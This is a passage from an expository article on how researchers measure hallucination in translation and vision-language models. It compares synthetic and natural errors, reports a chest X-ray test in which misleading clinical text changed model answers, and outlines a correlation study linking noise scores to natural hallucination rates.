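The evidence from translation is more limited, because nobody has checked the detector's results on natural errors. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a detector on their false translations, and it separated false from correct test sentences with an AUC of 0.970. Without the Sinhala source, its AUC fell to chance, so it was comparing the two languages. But a version trained and tested without Sinhala still reached 0.850, so the artificial changes had evidently left traces in the English that a detector could learn. Training a detector without the source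 is the counterpart of a text-only run, and any test built on synthetic errors should include this check.

They then ran the detector on 1,485 translations from each of eight systems. It flagged between 51 and 433 per system. On the test data, it flagged 4.5% of correct translations, which would be about 67 in a set of 1,485. All 51 flags for the best system could therefore be false alarms.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's paper recounts a critique by Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2023), who argued that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from those that translation systems make. Guerreiro and colleagues found that a system's own confidence in a translation often detected natural hallucinations about as well as much more complex measures. On Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's synthetic data, however, the best combination of signals gave confidence no weight. A developer who relied on that result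 might discard a signal that works on natural errors. The comparison is somewhat biased against confidence as a signal, because the detector was trained on the same kinds of artificial error used in the test.

### Why researchers still use synthetic errors

Natural errors are hard to label. When two experts marked hallucinated areas in 50 restored images for Kim and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tester who changes "red" to "blue" in a caption knows exactly where the error is, as long as the new word is false.

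Natural errors are also becoming rarer as models improve. If 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences are wrong, people have to read about 7,700 sentences to find 500 errors. Jing and colleagues used synthetic errors because their data contained too few hallucinations.

They could also control the amount of error, which isn't possible with natural data. They took 51 summaries of five sentences each and replaced the sentences one at a time with false versions, so the share of false sentences rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. This showed how each judge's score changed as a summary got worse. The step size is approximate because one sentence can contain several facts.

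Perhaps the best argument for synthetic corruption is that only a controlled change shows what caused an error. If a model calls a red bus blue in ordinary use, the cause could be poor lighting, the model's prior or a misleading sentence earlier in the conversation. If only the caption changed, the caption is the cause. This justifies using corrupted text to study how a model combines its sources, but the resulting error rate doesn't estimate the natural one. Barua and colleagues' weights carried over from random words to fluent false passages, but both kinds of corruption were artificial.

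### Conflicting text with chest X-rays

A tester can narrow the gap between synthetic corruption and real hallucination by choosing a setting where text and images sometimes conflict in practice. For example, radiologists read a chest X-ray together with the reason for the scan and any earlier reports, and an AI system may also receive a draft note. Any of these texts can be out of date, mistaken or about another patient.

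*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models on 240 real X-rays. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding and chose a plausible wrong one. The misleading texts were clinical texts rewritten to suggest the wrong finding, with details such as location and severity kept the same. The models chose among 12 possible findings.

The switch-to-wrong rate covers only the cases that a model got right from the image alone. It is the share of those that the model got wrong once it also had the text. Because any extra text might change an answer, the researchers measured this for reliable text too. These are the averages over the ten models:

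| Text | Switched with reliable text (%) | Switched with misleading text (%) | Share of misleading-text switches to the suggested finding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 31.3 | 45.6 | 64.2 |
| Earlier report | 28.1 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| Draft note | 13.3 | 78.1 | 85.3 |

The draft note clearly misled the models. The effect of the stated reason for the scan is less certain, because reliable text caused more than two thirds as many switches as misleading text. Some of these switches may be reasonable, since a genuine reason for a scan doesn't always point to what the scan shows.

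Misleading images also changed answers, but less predictably. When the researchers added another patient's X-ray or an arrow pointing to the wrong place, only 17.6% of the changed answers matched the suggested finding, compared with 74.6% for misleading text. Lee and colleagues caution that the images may have suggested the wrong finding less clearly than the text did.

The main weakness is that the models could hardly read the X-rays. Their accuracy from the image alone ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%, and guessing among 12 findings gives 8.3%. Llama-3.2-11B was right on 20 of the 240 cases, exactly the number expected from guessing. If it guessed again when given the text, it would switch its answer on about 92% of those 20 cases even if it ignored the text. The difference between text and images stayed about the same when the researchers kept only models with at least 20% accuracy, so the weakest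 models don't explain that result.

The texts are realistic, but the test doesn't measure how often clinical notes are wrong. If 2% of draft notes suggested the wrong finding, a switch rate of 78% would spoil about 1.6% of the answers that a model would otherwise get right. Even the best of these models got 64% of the cases wrong from the image alone, so misreading the X-ray would be a far bigger problem in practice. A warning in the prompt may also help, since GPT-5.5 switched less often in a small trial when the prompt mentioned possible conflicts.

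### Testing whether noise scores predict hallucination

Showing that noise makes one model hallucinate more isn't enough. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026), for example, a version of LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated more in its image descriptions when researchers hid random patches of the image or added Gaussian noise. This doesn't tell us whether the models that suffer most from noise also hallucinate most on clean images. To find out, researchers have to compare many models:

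1. Choose models from many different families, and fix their versions and prompts.
2. Measure each model's noise error rate, the share of its correct answers that become wrong when the tester adds noise. Give every model the same damaged items.
3. Measure its natural hallucination rate on other, clean images with no added text. People should label the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
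4. Measure its ordinary error rate on a third set of clean items.
5. Correlate the noise error rate with the natural hallucination rate, and test whether the noise error rate still helps once the ordinary error rate is known.

The last step is necessary because good models tend to do well on everything. In Lee and colleagues' published scores, for instance, accuracy from the image alone and accuracy with a misleading draft note correlate at about 0.80 across the ten models. A noise score could easily predict hallucinations just because it reflects general ability, and ordinary accuracy is much easier to measure.

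The partial correlation removes the part that ordinary errors explain. If *N* is the noise error rate, *H* the natural hallucination rate and *A* the ordinary error rate, it is:

(*r*<sub>NH</sub> − *r*<sub>NA</sub> × *r*<sub>HA</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>NA</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>HA</sub>²)]

Suppose that noise errors and hallucinations have a correlation of 0.7, and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with ordinary errors. Controlling for ordinary errors reduces the correlation between noise errors and hallucinations to (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. With 30 models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the noise score might be useful or might add nothing.

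A reliable answer would take more models than most studies use. Researchers would need about 48 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.4. Models from one family often share training data and components, so 48 versions of three models wouldn't be enough. A stricter test would leave out one family at a time and check whether adding the noise score improves predictions for the omitted family.

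The natural rates also have to be precise, because random errors in them weaken the correlation. To measure a hallucination rate of 6.5% to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 2,300 independent sentences per model, and more if several sentences describe the same image.

A separate score for each kind of corruption would be useful. A model's score on noisy images might predict how often it invents objects, while its score on contradictory text might predict how often it repeats a user's mistakes. Combining them into one robustness score could hide both relationships.

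Nobody seems to have published this study for noise scores of vision-language models. The closest work is *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which scores models by the cues they rely on and tests whether the scores predict hallucinations on DASH-B and SCAM. DASH-B measures how often a model reports an object that isn't in the photograph. SCAM measures how much more often a model reports an absent object when a sticker in the picture names it.

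For nine held-out models, the rank correlation between reliance and hallucination had a 95% interval of 0.16 to 1.00 on DASH-B and 0.58 to 1.00 on SCAM. Both correlations were statistically significant, so a score from controlled tests can predict hallucinations elsewhere. But the DASH-B interval includes both a weak relationship and a perfect one. The stickers in SCAM are also misleading text, which makes it more like a noise test than ordinary use.

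The study checks its reliance score against estimates that use a model's confidence on the target questions, and it separately accounts for a model's general tendency to answer "yes". When the researchers calculated reliance from written yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities, the ranking of 30 models was almost the same (rank correlation 0.96). A similar study of noise could therefore include proprietary models that don't provide probabilities.

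A first test of whether noise errors correlate with natural hallucinations could use Saito and colleagues' labels, since people have already checked the captions of ten models. It would only require running a noise test and an ordinary accuracy test on the same models. But with so few models, even a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.92, before any adjustment for accuracy.
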